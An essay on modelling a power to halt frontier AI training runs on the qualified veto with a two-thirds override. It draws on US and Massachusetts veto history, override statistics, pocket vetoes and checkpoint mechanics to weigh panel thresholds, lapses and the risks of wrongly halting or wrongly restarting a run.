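# The qualified veto with a two-thirds override as a model for a power to halt frontier AI training

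## What a qualified veto is and what it would mean to apply one to a training run

A qualified veto is a power to block a measure unless a larger body overrides the veto by a supermajority vote. The best-known example is the US president's. When the president vetoes a bill that Congress has passed, the bill still becomes law if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it again. One person can therefore stop a bill that has majority support but falls short of two-thirds in either chamber.

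Developers make the most capable AI models in training runs, computations that keep thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Some people want a government, or the developer itself, to have the power to halt a run that seems dangerous. Whoever holds that power may use it badly. Under a qualified veto, a larger body could restart the run by a two-thirds vote. Whether it should be able to, and whether such a vote would limit harmful stops, depends largely on the details of how vetoes and training work.

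### How a qualified veto works

The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026) describes the US procedure. A majority of each chamber first passes a bill and sends it to the president, who has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign it or return it with written objections to the chamber where it began. That chamber copies the objections into its journal and reconsiders the bill. If two-thirds of the members voting pass it again, the bill and the objections go to the other chamber, where a two-thirds vote makes the bill law. This second round of voting is the override, and the share of votes it needs is the threshold. The clerks record how each member voted. Massachusetts adopted nearly the same steps in 1780, in a clause that Ballotpedia's *Chapter 1, Massachusetts Constitution* reproduces.

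A House override needs two-thirds of the members voting, provided a quorum is present, not two-thirds of the whole membership, according to House Practice's *Veto Procedure* (2024), a chapter of the official guide to the House's rules. That means 290 votes if all 435 representatives vote, but only 200 if 300 vote, which is less than half the House. An opponent of the bill who is absent therefore makes the override easier.

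The default, meaning what happens if nobody gathers enough votes to act, is just as important. In Congress, the default is that a vetoed bill dies. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither chamber has to hold an override vote, and that chambers have sent vetoed bills to committee instead. The House has put off a vote for as long as eight months. If the first chamber votes and falls short, the second does not vote. The bill's supporters therefore have to win in both chambers, while its opponents need only a little over a third of the votes in one chamber, or control over when a vote is scheduled. Before a veto, the default favors the bill, which becomes law unsigned if the president does nothing for ten days while Congress is sitting. In Benin, the president's silence counts as a veto.

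Bulmer (2017), in *Presidential Veto Powers*, a guide for people who draft constitutions, classifies vetoes by what it takes to override them. An absolute veto cannot be overridden. Chile's constitution of 1833 gave the president one, but democracies rarely allow absolute vetoes on policy grounds. They are more common where the president may object only that a bill is unconstitutional, because no majority can make an unconstitutional bill constitutional. A qualified veto can be overridden, and the most common threshold is two-thirds, as in Argentina, Mexico and Nigeria. Poland requires three-fifths. The Czech Republic and Peru require only an absolute majority, which is more than half of all members. Bulmer counts these as weak qualified vetoes, although an absolute majority is not a supermajority in the usual sense.

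The term "suspensive veto" has two meanings. Bulmer uses it for a veto that nobody can override until a set time has passed. In Ecuador, for example, legislators must wait a year and then need a two-thirds vote. In ConstitutionNet's *Suspensive Veto*, it means a veto that the majority that passed the bill can overrule, so the president may gain only a delay.

According to Bulmer, the usual reason for requiring more than a majority to override a veto is that a president should use the veto against partisan or divisive bills, and a bill that two-thirds of legislators pass again is neither. In practice, the president's objection raises the majority that the bill needs. Legislators often cannot find the extra votes, and then a qualified veto works like an absolute one.

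### What a training run is, and why it can stop and start again

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training sets these numbers. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The chips pass a batch of text through the model to get its predictions, typically of the next word or fragment of a word. They compute the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. Then they work backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, adjust the parameters slightly, and start on the next batch. Pre-training, which gives the model its basic abilities, can take thousands of chips weeks or months. Post-training, which refines the model afterwards, takes hundreds of chips days or weeks.

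Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2025 that training runs for frontier language models, the largest of their day by computation, had lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones. At the measured rate, runs would reach that limit in about 2027, with an estimated range of 2025 to 2029.

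Every training run of this size is interrupted at some point. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a Korean company's report on a cluster of 504 chips, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pre-training its Llama 3 405B model, or about one every three hours. Developers prepare for interruptions by saving checkpoints, which are copies of everything the computation needs in order to continue: the parameters, the running averages that help set the size of the next adjustment, the settings, and the state of the random number generator. When operators load a checkpoint, training resumes from the point where it was saved.

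Lablup measured how much time is lost when a training run stops. In the main phase of training a model with 102 billion parameters, the system saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, and each save took about 18 seconds. Across 23 sessions that ended abnormally, the average loss was just under an hour of training. Reloading the checkpoint and the data took 33 minutes on average. Operators who ended a session on purpose just after a checkpoint lost three to six minutes. Restarts can fail, and only 13 of 104 sessions that staff started by hand got as far as training. Checkpoints can fail too. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a model with 120 billion parameters, reports that the latest checkpoint, from step 3,009, was corrupt, so the developers went back to one from step 2,909.

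All of these delay a run by hours, or at worst a few days. A thirty-day halt delays it by 720 hours, during which the chips sit idle or the developer uses them for other work. Almost all the damage from a mistaken halt therefore comes from its length, and an override is useful roughly in proportion to its speed. An eight-month postponement, of the kind the House has allowed itself, would last about as long as the longest training run that Epoch AI thinks is worth doing.

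### Training, release and internal use

An order to stop training is different from an order to stop a model's release, and neither necessarily prevents the developer from using the model internally. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that Elon Musk announced in June 2026 that two of his companies were testing a new model privately. Musk added that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, was still improving it. Those tests could have continued under a ban on public release. A halt to training would have stopped the reinforcement learning, but the companies could still have used the existing version.

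This is possible because a checkpoint already contains a working model. The model released in *Reversible Foundations* was the checkpoint from step 5,161, although the training log runs to step 5,184. If an official stops a run two-thirds of the way through, the developer still has whatever the run has produced by then. The developer can use it unless the order also covers use, and a thief who copies it can use it too.

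Halting a run does not stop a developer's research either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, drew on evidence from the stock-market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers. Before the final run, which produces the named model, companies also spend computation on smaller experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. An official who halts the final run stops the most visible part of this work but only a minority of the computation.

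There is still a case for aiming at training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that current governance concentrates on how people use and deploy AI, and that preventing the most dangerous systems from being built would be safer. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would block every run above a set amount of computation, partly through hardware that can shut a large cluster down. This limit would apply to all developers, whereas a veto applies to a single bill, so the nearest equivalent of a veto would be a decision about a single run.

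### The template and its open choices

In this model, the training run corresponds to the bill, the halt to the veto, and a panel's two-thirds vote to the override. An official orders a particular run to stop and gives written reasons. The developer saves a checkpoint and stops the run. The panel considers the reasons and votes. If two-thirds of those voting want to lift the halt, the run resumes from the checkpoint; otherwise, it stays stopped. This procedure is a hypothetical for analysis and does not come from the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that would let the government halt a model's development, or from any other AI bill.

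Congress has already passed a bill before the president sees it, so in an override members repeat their own decision with the president's objections in front of them. A training run has no equivalent earlier vote, because the developer began it without the panel's approval. A government could require the panel to approve large runs in advance, but that would be a licensing system, which is much more burdensome. Without advance approval, a run that never needed a vote would need two-thirds of the panel to continue after a veto.

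The template also leaves open who orders the halt, which could be the head of a regulator, a minister, or an officer inside the company. A regulator loses little from a halt and may see only part of the evidence. A company officer sees more of it but works for the firm that loses money. The law or the company's rules would also have to set the grounds on which the official may act. The reasoning about unconstitutional bills has some force here. If the official halts a run because it is producing a dangerous model, a large vote cannot make the model safe, and the vote is useful only to the extent that the panel's members are good judges of the danger.

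The panel's membership and size therefore matter more than they do in a legislature. On a panel of three, two-thirds is two votes, the same as a majority, so the supermajority rule has no effect. On a panel of five, it is four votes, so any two members can keep the halt in place. On a panel of nine, it is six votes, but if three members are absent and the rule counts only those voting, four members, fewer than half the panel, can restart the run.

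Applying a qualified veto to a training run raises the question of whether the halt takes effect before the panel votes. The question hardly arises with a bill, because a bill awaiting an override vote has no legal force. A training run, however, is already under way. If it continues until the vote, a mistaken order does the developer almost no harm, but a correct one may come too late. If it stops immediately, the run is delayed for as long as the panel takes to decide, whether or not the official was right.

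A halt can also be set to lapse, ending automatically on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Without a lapse, the halt stands if the panel does nothing, as a president's veto stands if Congress does nothing, so the developer has to get the panel to hold a vote and then win it. A lapse lets the run resume by default, so the official has to keep making the case for the halt. If a halt lapses after thirty days and the panel takes sixty to meet, the override threshold never applies. Bulmer sketches a veto that combines a lapse with an override threshold, but knows of no constitution that has one. A supermajority could override it at any time, and a simple or absolute majority could do so once a fixed period had passed. For a training run, an override would take two-thirds in the first weeks and a majority afterwards, so a minority of the panel could delay a restart but not block it permanently.

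A pause power would need its own rules on two further points that legislative practice already settles. The House cannot amend a vetoed bill, so its members must pass or reject it unchanged, but a panel might prefer to restart a run on conditions, such as extra tests at each checkpoint. Once Congress overrides a veto, the bill is law and the president cannot veto it again. A training run continues for weeks after the panel restarts it, so the official could order a new halt the next day unless the rules forbid it.

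### The two errors

A pause power with an override can go wrong in two ways. An unjustified halt causes losses greater than the harm it prevents. A wrongful lifting is an override that ends a justified halt. Suppose a test suggests that a half-trained model can plan cyberattacks, and an official stops the run. If the test was faulty and the model harmless, the halt was unjustified, even if it looked sensible at the time. If the test was sound and the panel restarts the run because the developer argues well, the lifting was wrongful. The people voting will often be unable to tell whether the test was sound.

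The override threshold affects both the risk of lifting a sound halt and the risk of keeping a mistaken one. Bulmer describes a similar trade-off for constitutions, where a high threshold lets a small minority block laws that a country needs and a low one does little to restrain a hasty or corrupt majority. On a panel of nine, requiring six votes instead of five to lift a halt makes both sound and mistaken halts harder to lift. How much the extra vote helps depends on how likely the members are to tell the two apart.

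An override also affects the two errors somewhat differently. If the order takes effect at once, the panel can shorten an unjustified halt but cannot prevent it, unless the official expects to lose the vote and so never gives the order. That is plausible, since Bulmer notes that a veto can shape bills without the president ever using it. The prospect of an override might restrain an official in the same way, including one who would have been right to order a halt.

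The two errors also do different kinds of harm. After an unjustified halt, the developer has lost time but still has the checkpoint, whereas if a halt is wrongly lifted, the official may be able to stop the run again but cannot undo what somebody did with the model in the meantime. This is the best argument for requiring more than a bare majority to lift a halt. The argument is weaker when delay is itself harmful, for instance if a less careful developer takes the lead during the halt or if the model would have been useful in medicine.

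## Massachusetts, 1780: from an absolute veto to a two-thirds override

The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 is the oldest written constitution still in force, and the framers of the US Constitution adopted its two-thirds override. Its main author, John Adams, later the second US president, proposed giving the governor an absolute veto, which the legislature could not override, but the convention rejected it. The delegates argued over several points that a pause power would raise again, such as whether one person or a council should hold the veto. The state's recent record also shows how little a two-thirds threshold can matter.

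### Adams's draft and Gerry's objection

After royal government collapsed in Massachusetts, an elected house and council ran the state without a governor. In 1778 the towns rejected a constitution written by the legislature. *Construction of the Massachusetts Constitution* (Taylor, 1980) describes the second attempt. The towns chose 311 delegates for a special convention, which met in September 1779 and named a drafting committee of thirty. The committee passed the work to three of its members, who left the writing to Adams.

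Adams's *Report of a Constitution or Form of Government* gave the governor "a negative upon all the laws" ("negative" was then a common word for a veto). The stated purpose was to let the governor preserve the independence of the executive and the courts.

Elbridge Gerry, a Massachusetts member of the Continental Congress, had heard about the plan. In a letter of 12 October 1779, he granted that such a veto might be wise in general but warned that it could do great injury. He suggested limiting it to laws that affected the executive's own powers, on the principle that the best officers are generally those "whose powers are least subject to Abuse".

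In *To Elbridge Gerry, 4 November 1779*, Adams replied that the legislature needed three branches. The draft already let the house and the senate block each other absolutely, and Adams wanted the governor to have the same power over both. He thought Massachusetts had so many rich and ambitious men that their factions would disturb the peace unless the governor had this power. He called the executive the "Reservoir of Wisdom" and predicted that, without a veto, the legislature would run it down "like a Hare before the Hunters". If the veto is for self-defense, an override weakens it, because the governor loses protection when legislators are most united, which may be when he most needs it.

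Adams had justified a veto over every law by a fairly narrow purpose, and Gerry wanted to limit the veto to that purpose. A pause power involves the same choice. The law could let an official halt any training run, with the override available to correct mistakes, or allow halts only on strict grounds, such as a failed test for a named danger. Strict grounds would prevent some unjustified halts from being ordered, which an override cannot do directly. But somebody would have to decide whether the grounds were met, and the official could not halt a run over a danger that nobody had named in advance.

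### How the convention voted

Adams predicted in a letter to the physician Benjamin Rush, also dated 4 November, that the convention would greatly alter the draft. He sailed for Europe on 15 November, and the delegates took up the veto without him in Boston the following February.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Journal of the Convention for Framing a Constitution of Government* gives the number of delegates who voted for a motion and the number present. On 21 February 1780, 39 of 72 voted to make the governor's veto depend on the consent of the Council, a small group of advisers. They reversed themselves that afternoon, when 40 of 71 voted to reconsider. Only 32 of 76 then voted for Adams's absolute veto. Taylor puts the margin of defeat at eight votes, but these figures imply twelve if everyone present voted.

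The next day the convention asked a committee of five to devise a way for the governor to review laws, and on 23 February the committee proposed the two-thirds override. Some delegates offered an amendment to keep the absolute veto for every law except those for the military defense of the state, which the legislature could have passed again over the governor's objections. Presumably they did not want one person to be able to block a defense measure in the middle of a war. Only 20 of 73 voted for the amendment. A pause power could be split in a similar way, with an absolute veto for the gravest dangers and an override for everything else.

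Two further motions concerned the threshold. One, to strike out the words "two thirds", failed. The other would have required as many members to be present for the override as had been present when the bill first passed. The delegates moved on without voting on it, although their own rules similarly barred the convention from reconsidering a vote unless at least as many members were present as when it was taken. On an AI panel, such a rule would stop a few members from restarting a run while their colleagues were away, but it would also let members keep a halt in place by not attending.

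Of the 68 delegates present, 44 voted to accept the whole proposal, just under two-thirds. Fewer than a quarter of the convention's 311 delegates took part in any of these votes. Joseph Hawley, a prominent critic, complained that the convention had set no quorum.

In a letter of 1812, Adams misremembered who had removed the absolute veto and blamed the drafting committee. The full convention removed it. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 8* shows that the committee's printed report still contained the absolute veto.

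Adams never accepted the override. According to Taylor, Adams warned in 1789 that Congress might use its own override to pass an unconstitutional law. That objection lost much of its force after courts later established that they could strike down such laws. It has more force for a training run, because no court could reverse the harm if a halt were wrongly lifted.

### One governor instead of a council

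New York had already been using the two-thirds rule since 1777, but had given the veto to a Council of Revision made up of the governor, the chancellor (a senior judge), and the judges of the state supreme court, according to the encyclopedia entry *Council of Revision, New York*. The council's job was to stop unconstitutional laws. Two-thirds of the legislature could override it, and the process usually had to finish within ten days, according to EBSCO's summary of the constitution. In one of the council's vetoes, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Veto Message*, Governor George Clinton objected to a bill that would have given a council of safety both legislative and executive powers.

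Massachusetts kept New York's threshold but gave the veto to the governor alone. In an address to the voters, the convention argued that one person should review bills, partly to keep the laws accurate and systematic, and partly to keep a balance between the branches of government. It chose the governor because the whole state elected him, whereas each town or county elected only its own legislators. The delegates also gave each house a veto over the other, because they thought any assembly with a common interest was as liable as an individual to "mistake, bias and prejudice".

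New York eventually came to the same view. Lincoln (2018), in *The Second Constitution, 1821*, a chapter from a history of the state's constitution, quotes an assembly committee that proposed reform in January 1820. The committee could not point to any serious harm the council had done, but it objected that the council did not answer to the voters, who would have no remedy if it ever blocked something important.

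That November, the legislature passed a bill to call a constitutional convention, and the council vetoed it the same day. The council objected that the bill did not first ask the people whether they wanted a convention, and that voters would have to accept or reject the new constitution as a whole. The four judges split evenly, and Governor DeWitt Clinton cast the deciding vote for the veto. The objections were reasonable, but the council's members were judging a bill that threatened their own power, because the convention could have abolished the council. A convention did abolish it in 1821. As Gotham Gazette notes, New York then gave the veto to its governor and kept the two-thirds override.

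The case for a single official is weaker for AI than it was for Massachusetts, where it rested on annual elections that let voters remove a governor who used the veto badly. The head of a regulator is usually appointed, and a company's safety officer answers to the company. Putting one person in charge would still make it clear whom to blame for a bad halt, but a small council of technical experts might order fewer bad halts. The New York council's same-day veto suggests that such a body need not be slow.

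### The clause and its deadline

The 1780 clause, which Ballotpedia reproduces, requires the legislature to send every bill to the governor. A veto then follows almost the same steps as in Congress, starting with the governor's written objections and ending with a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override.

On 25 February, two days after accepting the override, the delegates added a requirement to record each member's vote by name. Such a rule might change how members of an AI panel behave, because the record would show who voted to restart a dangerous run or to keep a harmless one idle, though a member who hopes to work for the developer later might prefer to keep their vote secret.

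The governor originally had five days to act on a bill. If the governor did nothing in that time, the bill became law. The stated purpose was "to prevent unnecessary delays". The deadline is now ten days.

This part of the clause would transfer well to AI. A developer could notify the official before starting a large run, much as the legislature lays a bill before the governor, and the run could go ahead unless the official objected in writing within a fixed time. This would be lighter than a license, because the developer would not need anyone's approval. Some disputes would also arise earlier, before the chips are committed to the run, when delay costs less. Advance notice would not cover dangers that appear only during training, so the official would still need a power to halt a run under way.

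Massachusetts has since given its governors milder tools. Under a power added in 1918, the governor can return a bill within five days (50 Constitutions, *Articles of Amendment*) and, according to Ballotpedia, can use that power to recommend an amendment. In spending bills, the governor can also strike out or reduce single items and sign the rest. In 2024, for example, Governor Maura Healey cut the budget for a science program at community colleges from $4.7 million to $3.6 million. For a training run, the equivalent would be an order to drop one part of the training, or to add a test, while the rest continued. An official who can issue only one, drastic order may use it too rarely, or use it when a milder one would have been enough.

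### Fifteen vetoes and fifteen overrides

Governor Healey vetoed 15 budget items in the 2025 session, and the legislature overrode every one. *Beacon Hill Roll Call* gives the House figures in the Greenfield Recorder (2026) and the Senate figures in the Daily Hampshire Gazette.

| 2025 session | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 when full | 39 |
| Democrats | 133 | 33 |
| Votes needed to override if all vote | 107 | 26 |
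| Votes the governor needed to keep a veto | 54 | 14 |
| Most votes the governor received | 24 | 5 |
| Vetoes overridden | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Unanimous overrides | 3 | 8 |

Democrats held about 83 percent of the House. If all 160 members voted, Democrats could override a veto on their own even if 26 of them defected. To sustain a veto, the governor would have needed all 27 of the other members and 27 Democrats. She got no Democratic votes in either chamber.

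Healey is a Democrat, but her only support came from the opposition. Democratic legislators voted together to protect their own budget, and a two-thirds threshold does little to restrain a party that holds well over two-thirds of the seats and votes as a block. In effect, Massachusetts had a majority override in 2025. Kentucky has one by law, and its Republican legislators overrode almost every veto by a Democratic governor in 2026, according to MultiState (2026), a government-relations firm. In Kansas, a Republican supermajority overrode about two-thirds of another Democratic governor's vetoes. Overrides are much rarer elsewhere, and by June only nine states had overridden a veto that session.

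None of this shows that Healey's vetoes were mistaken. The House voted 143 to 11 to restore $1.5 million for sewer rate relief, but the same legislators had already approved the spending. The Greenfield Recorder's *Beacon Hill Roll Call* (2025) quotes Paul Craney of the Massachusetts Fiscal Alliance, who called her vetoes "an extremely small step toward restraint" that legislators could not accept. Craney may be wrong about the budget, but the vote does not prove it. These were also small budget items, and Democrats might have split over a more divisive bill.

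The lesson for an AI panel is that a two-thirds threshold can fail to protect a halt if one interest chooses most of the members. Suppose six votes out of nine can lift a halt, and a minister who wants faster AI development appoints seven of the nine members. The official's halts would then last only as long as the minister's appointees allowed, however strong the evidence for a halt. Raising the threshold to eight would help only until the minister appointed another member. Dividing the appointments among several bodies, so that no single interest could fill two-thirds of the seats, would be safer.

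An override can take time even when it is sure to pass. The Greenfield Recorder reported that the House restored the sewer money in the week of 6 October 2025 and that the Senate followed about two weeks later, in the week of 20 October, by 38 to 0. If a developer had to win two such votes to lift a halt, its chips could sit idle for about two weeks even if almost nobody supported the halt.

A veto can also stand because one chamber never votes on it. In 2024 the House voted 155 to 2 to override Healey's cut to the college science program, but the Senate did not act, so the cut stood, according to the Greenfield Recorder's *Beacon Hill Roll Call* (2024). A veto would also survive if it reached legislators after their last voting session. An AI panel could avoid this problem if it were a single chamber that had to vote by a fixed date, and if the halt lapsed when the panel missed that date.

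## The US presidential veto: why two-thirds, and how often it is overridden

The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 to draft the US Constitution adopted a two-thirds override in June, raised the threshold to three-quarters in August, and returned to two-thirds in September, five days before they signed. Their arguments are still useful to anyone choosing a threshold for an AI panel, because most concern who holds the veto and who votes on the override.

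### Three decisions in Philadelphia

James Madison of Virginia took notes throughout the convention, where each state cast one vote. His notes for 4 June, in ConSource's *Monday June 4. In Committee of the whole*, record a proposal by Elbridge Gerry, who had warned Adams about the absolute veto eight years earlier. His proposal would let the executive block any law unless a certain fraction of each chamber passed it again, and it left the fraction blank. James Wilson of Pennsylvania and Alexander Hamilton of New York moved to strike out the override. Wilson argued that without an absolute veto, the legislature could reduce the executive to nothing whenever it liked. He and Hamilton saw little danger that a president would overuse the veto.

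Benjamin Franklin had seen an absolute veto in colonial Pennsylvania, where he said governors sold their consent. He said no good law could pass without a private bargain, and the assembly eventually sent the governor payment orders along with its bills. When settlers in the west were under attack, the governor refused to agree to defense measures until the assembly exempted his estate from taxation. Wilson replied that the new executive would be elected and receive a fixed salary.

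Madison thought an override set at the right proportion would serve the same purpose as an absolute veto, because an executive would rarely have the firmness to resist the legislature without the support of some of its members. All ten states present voted against the absolute veto.

Pierce Butler of South Carolina then proposed letting the executive only suspend a law for a fixed period. Gerry objected that a suspension could do all the harm of blocking a useful law without properly checking a bad one, and all ten states voted no. The same objection applies to a halt on AI training that lapses after thirty days, since it would delay a harmless run for no benefit and let a dangerous one resume. The objection is weaker if the official spends the thirty days on tests that could show whether the run is dangerous. After rejecting Butler's proposal, the delegates filled the blank in Gerry's motion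 with two-thirds, without recorded debate, and approved the motion by eight states to two.

The delegates discussed the threshold again on 15 August, according to the notes that Alderfer introduces in *CC Day 61*. Madison wanted the Supreme Court's judges to review bills alongside the president. Overriding an objection from either would take two-thirds of each chamber, and overriding both would take three-quarters. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina feared that this would draw judges into party politics, and the motion lost by eight states to three. A threshold that rises with a second objection would suit a power to halt AI training better than it suited the judges' review of bills. A panel might need two-thirds to lift a halt that the regulator alone had ordered, and three-quarters if an outside evaluator had reached the same conclusion from its own tests. Two independent assessments are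 better evidence than one, but an evaluator who had only read the regulator's report would add very little.

After the delegates refused to involve the judges, they looked for another way to strengthen the veto. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania complained that state legislatures kept issuing paper money after seeing the damage it did. Daniel Carroll of Maryland pointed out that the convention had chosen two-thirds before it fixed the quorum. The quorum was now a bare majority of members, so 17 representatives and eight senators might carry a measure. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina moved to raise the override to three-quarters, and the motion passed with six states in favor, four against and Pennsylvania divided.

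The three-quarters threshold did little to address Carroll's concern about small quorums. The House was to begin with 65 members, and the Senate would have 26 once all thirteen states had joined. With the smallest quorum in each chamber, an override would have taken 22 representatives and ten senators at two-thirds, or 25 and eleven at three-quarters. An AI panel with the same concern should raise its quorum or base the threshold on its whole membership instead of the members present.

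On 12 September, Williamson himself moved to return to two-thirds, according to the National Park Service's *September 12, 1787*. In the debate, much of which Throckmorton quotes in *The 1787 Constitutional Convention*, George Mason of Virginia worried about repeals, because a president can veto a bill that repeals a bad law and a high threshold makes that veto harder to override. Pinckney objected to giving so much power to a few senators led by the president. In a full Senate of 26, seven senators could have sustained a veto under the three-quarters rule, compared with nine under two-thirds.

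Morris answered that unstable laws were the greater danger, and that voters could replace an obstructive president after four years. Madison also preferred three-quarters, but he reminded the delegates that the people would now elect the president for four years, whereas the August plan had been for the legislature to elect him for seven. As for repeals, he expected legislators to put time limits on doubtful laws, so that supporters would have to renew them. The motion carried, and Article I, section 7 of the Constitution has required two-thirds ever since.

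Madison's reminder is also relevant to a power to pause AI training. A president who owed the office to Congress would have been slow to veto its bills, and a high override threshold might have made him somewhat more willing. By the same reasoning, a safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss needs more protection than a regulator with a fixed term. But a higher override threshold would be an odd way to protect the officer, because it wouldn't prevent the dismissal.

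### Hamilton's defense of losing good laws

Hamilton had wanted an absolute veto, but he defended the qualified one while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. In his March 1788 essay, reproduced by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution as *Federalist 73* (2024), he conceded that a power to prevent bad laws is also a power to prevent good ones. He gave this objection little weight because he thought that laws changed too often and that an institution that kept things as they were was "much more likely to do good than harm". In the version in *The Federalist Papers*, he ends the passage by claiming that stopping a number of bad laws will amply make up for losing a few good ones.

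This is an argument about expected costs. If vetoes stop *b* bad bills, each of which would have done harm *H*, and *g* good bills, each of which would have brought benefit *G*, the veto is worth having when

*b* × *H* > *g* × *G*.

Hamilton assumes that the harm from an average bad bill is larger than the benefit from an average good one. He also thinks frequent change is itself harmful, which makes bad laws worse and good laws less valuable. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the president has to be right about more than half of vetoes for the veto to do more good than harm. If the benefit is five times the harm, the president has to be right about more than five in six.

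Doing nothing can also be harmful, as in Franklin's story about the frontier, where keeping things the same did not help settlers who needed the assembly to pay for their defense. Hamilton's premise is most convincing when the status quo is tolerable and supporters of a failed bill can try again next year.

For AI, the premise fits an irreversible danger, such as the theft of a dangerous model, much better than it fits a race, because ordering one developer to stop does not keep things as they are while its competitors are still training. Hamilton's dislike of instability also counts to some extent against a pause power, since an official who repeatedly stops and restarts training makes it hard for anyone to plan.

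### How often Congress succeeds

U.S. presidents issued 2,599 vetoes from 1789 through January 2026. This total adds the two bills Trump vetoed in December 2025 to the 2,597 vetoes counted in the U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump*, which lists none for his second term. Of the 2,599 vetoes, 1,533 were regular vetoes, in which the president returns the bill to Congress, and 1,066 were pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override. Congress has overridden 112 of the regular vetoes.

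| Vetoes counted, through January 2026 | Vetoes | Overrides | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and pocket vetoes | 2,599 | 112 | 4.3% |
| Regular vetoes only | 1,533 | 112 | 7.3% |
| Regular vetoes, excluding Cleveland and Franklin Roosevelt | 815 | 96 | 11.8% |
| Regular vetoes since 1961 | 268 | 39 | 14.6% |

The override rate is usually given as 7.3 percent, which excludes pocket vetoes because Congress cannot vote on them. Grover Cleveland and Franklin Roosevelt lowered this rate considerably. They issued 718 regular vetoes between them, nearly half of the total, and Congress overrode only 16. The Congressional Research Service (2019) warns that the large number of vetoes before 1961 pulls the rate down. Since 1961, Congress has overridden about one regular veto in seven.

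Even that understates how often an override succeeds when Congress attempts one. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* lists 12 vetoes by Bush, six override attempts and four overrides. Congress therefore overrode a third of his vetoes but succeeded in two-thirds of its attempts. Congressional leaders have little reason to hold an override vote they expect to lose, so many vetoes stand without one.

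The override rate also varies widely with politics. Congress overrode 15 of Andrew Johnson's 21 regular vetoes in the 1860s and none of Joe Biden's 13. In Massachusetts, all 15 override attempts succeeded. Nobody could therefore predict from the threshold alone how often an AI panel would lift a halt.

None of these figures measures how many vetoes were mistaken. A low override rate could mean that presidents mostly veto bad bills, or that Congress mostly fails to override vetoes of good ones. Presidents also consider the likely override vote before vetoing a bill. If they avoid vetoes they expect Congress to override, the override power restrains them in ways the count doesn't include.

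### The pocket veto

If Congress adjourns before the president's ten days for returning a bill are over, no chamber is in session to receive it. The bill then dies unless the president signs it before the ten days end. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* explains that such a bill does not go through the override process. The president has returned nothing for Congress to reconsider, and need not give formal objections.

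The House Clerk's *Presidential Vetoes (1789 to Present)* calls the pocket veto an absolute veto because Congress cannot override it. In 1864, Abraham Lincoln pocket-vetoed the Wade-Davis bill, which set terms for new governments in the states that had seceded. Its supporters could only pass a new bill, which Lincoln could have vetoed again. About 41 percent of all presidential vetoes have been pocket vetoes. The Constitutional Convention had rejected an absolute veto by ten states to none, but the rule on adjournment partly restored it.

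Presidents and Congress have disagreed about which breaks allow a pocket veto. According to Brookings (2024), presidents have sometimes returned a bill during a break in a session while claiming to have pocket-vetoed it. Congress treated these as regular vetoes, which it could override. In modern practice, each chamber authorizes an officer to receive vetoes while members are away, so a pocket veto is possible only after the final session of a two-year Congress. The official counts include one pocket veto by Bill Clinton and none since.

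An AI panel could create the same gap by accident. Suppose it meets once a quarter and an official halts a run the day after a meeting. The official then has an absolute veto for the next three months, whatever the override threshold. The panel would need a fixed date for the vote and, like Congress now, somebody always available to receive the order.

### The veto pivot

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel uses the term "veto pivot" for the legislator whose vote decides whether an override succeeds. Suppose 100 legislators are numbered by how much they want to spend on cleaning up rivers, so that legislator 1 prefers a spending level of 1 and legislator 100 prefers a level of 100. Current spending is 30. The president prefers 10 and would veto any increase. Each legislator votes for whichever option is closer to their own number.

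A bill would raise spending from 30 to 50. Legislators 41 to 100 vote for it because their preferred levels are above 40, the midpoint. Their 60 votes are enough to pass the bill, but an override needs 67, so the president's veto stands.

To get 67 votes, the bill's supporters need everyone from legislator 34 upwards, which makes legislator 34 the veto pivot. Legislator 34 prefers 37 to the current 30, because 37 is three away and 30 is four away, but prefers 30 to 39. If the supporters cut their bill to 37, it gets exactly 67 votes and survives a veto.

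Now suppose current spending is 40. Legislators 46 to 100, a majority of 55, would vote to raise it to 50. But legislator 34 already thinks 40 is too much, so no increase can survive a veto, and spending stays at 40.

On a nine-member AI panel that needs six votes to lift a halt, the pivot is the fourth most cautious member. With a simple majority, it would be the fifth. The developer has to persuade the pivot, perhaps by offering more tests or tighter security. But ranking members by fixed preferences suits a budget dispute better than a dispute about whether an AI model is dangerous. Panel members may want the same thing and disagree about the evidence, so a good test result could persuade several of them at once.

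Support in Congress can also shift after a veto, for reasons that have little to do with the bill. In December 2025, Trump vetoed a bill on a Colorado water pipeline and another that would have given the Miccosukee Tribe more control over part of the Florida Everglades. Both had passed the House and Senate unanimously, according to CBS News' *House fails to override Trump's vetoes of 2 bills that passed unanimously*. On 8 January 2026, the House failed to override either veto. The votes were 248 to 177 for the pipeline bill and 236 to 188 for the Everglades bill, or about 58 and 56 percent, according to Axios' *House Republicans vote to sustain Trump vetoes* (2026).

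The texts of the bills had not changed. E&E News reported in *House fails to override Trump vetoes* that all 213 Democrats voted to override the pipeline veto, but only 35 Republicans joined them. Trump had acknowledged political reasons for the vetoes. Jeff Hurd, a Republican who co-sponsored the pipeline bill, said that the bill authorized no new construction spending and only changed how the project's costs would be repaid (Price and Kinnard, *Trump issues the first vetoes of his term*).

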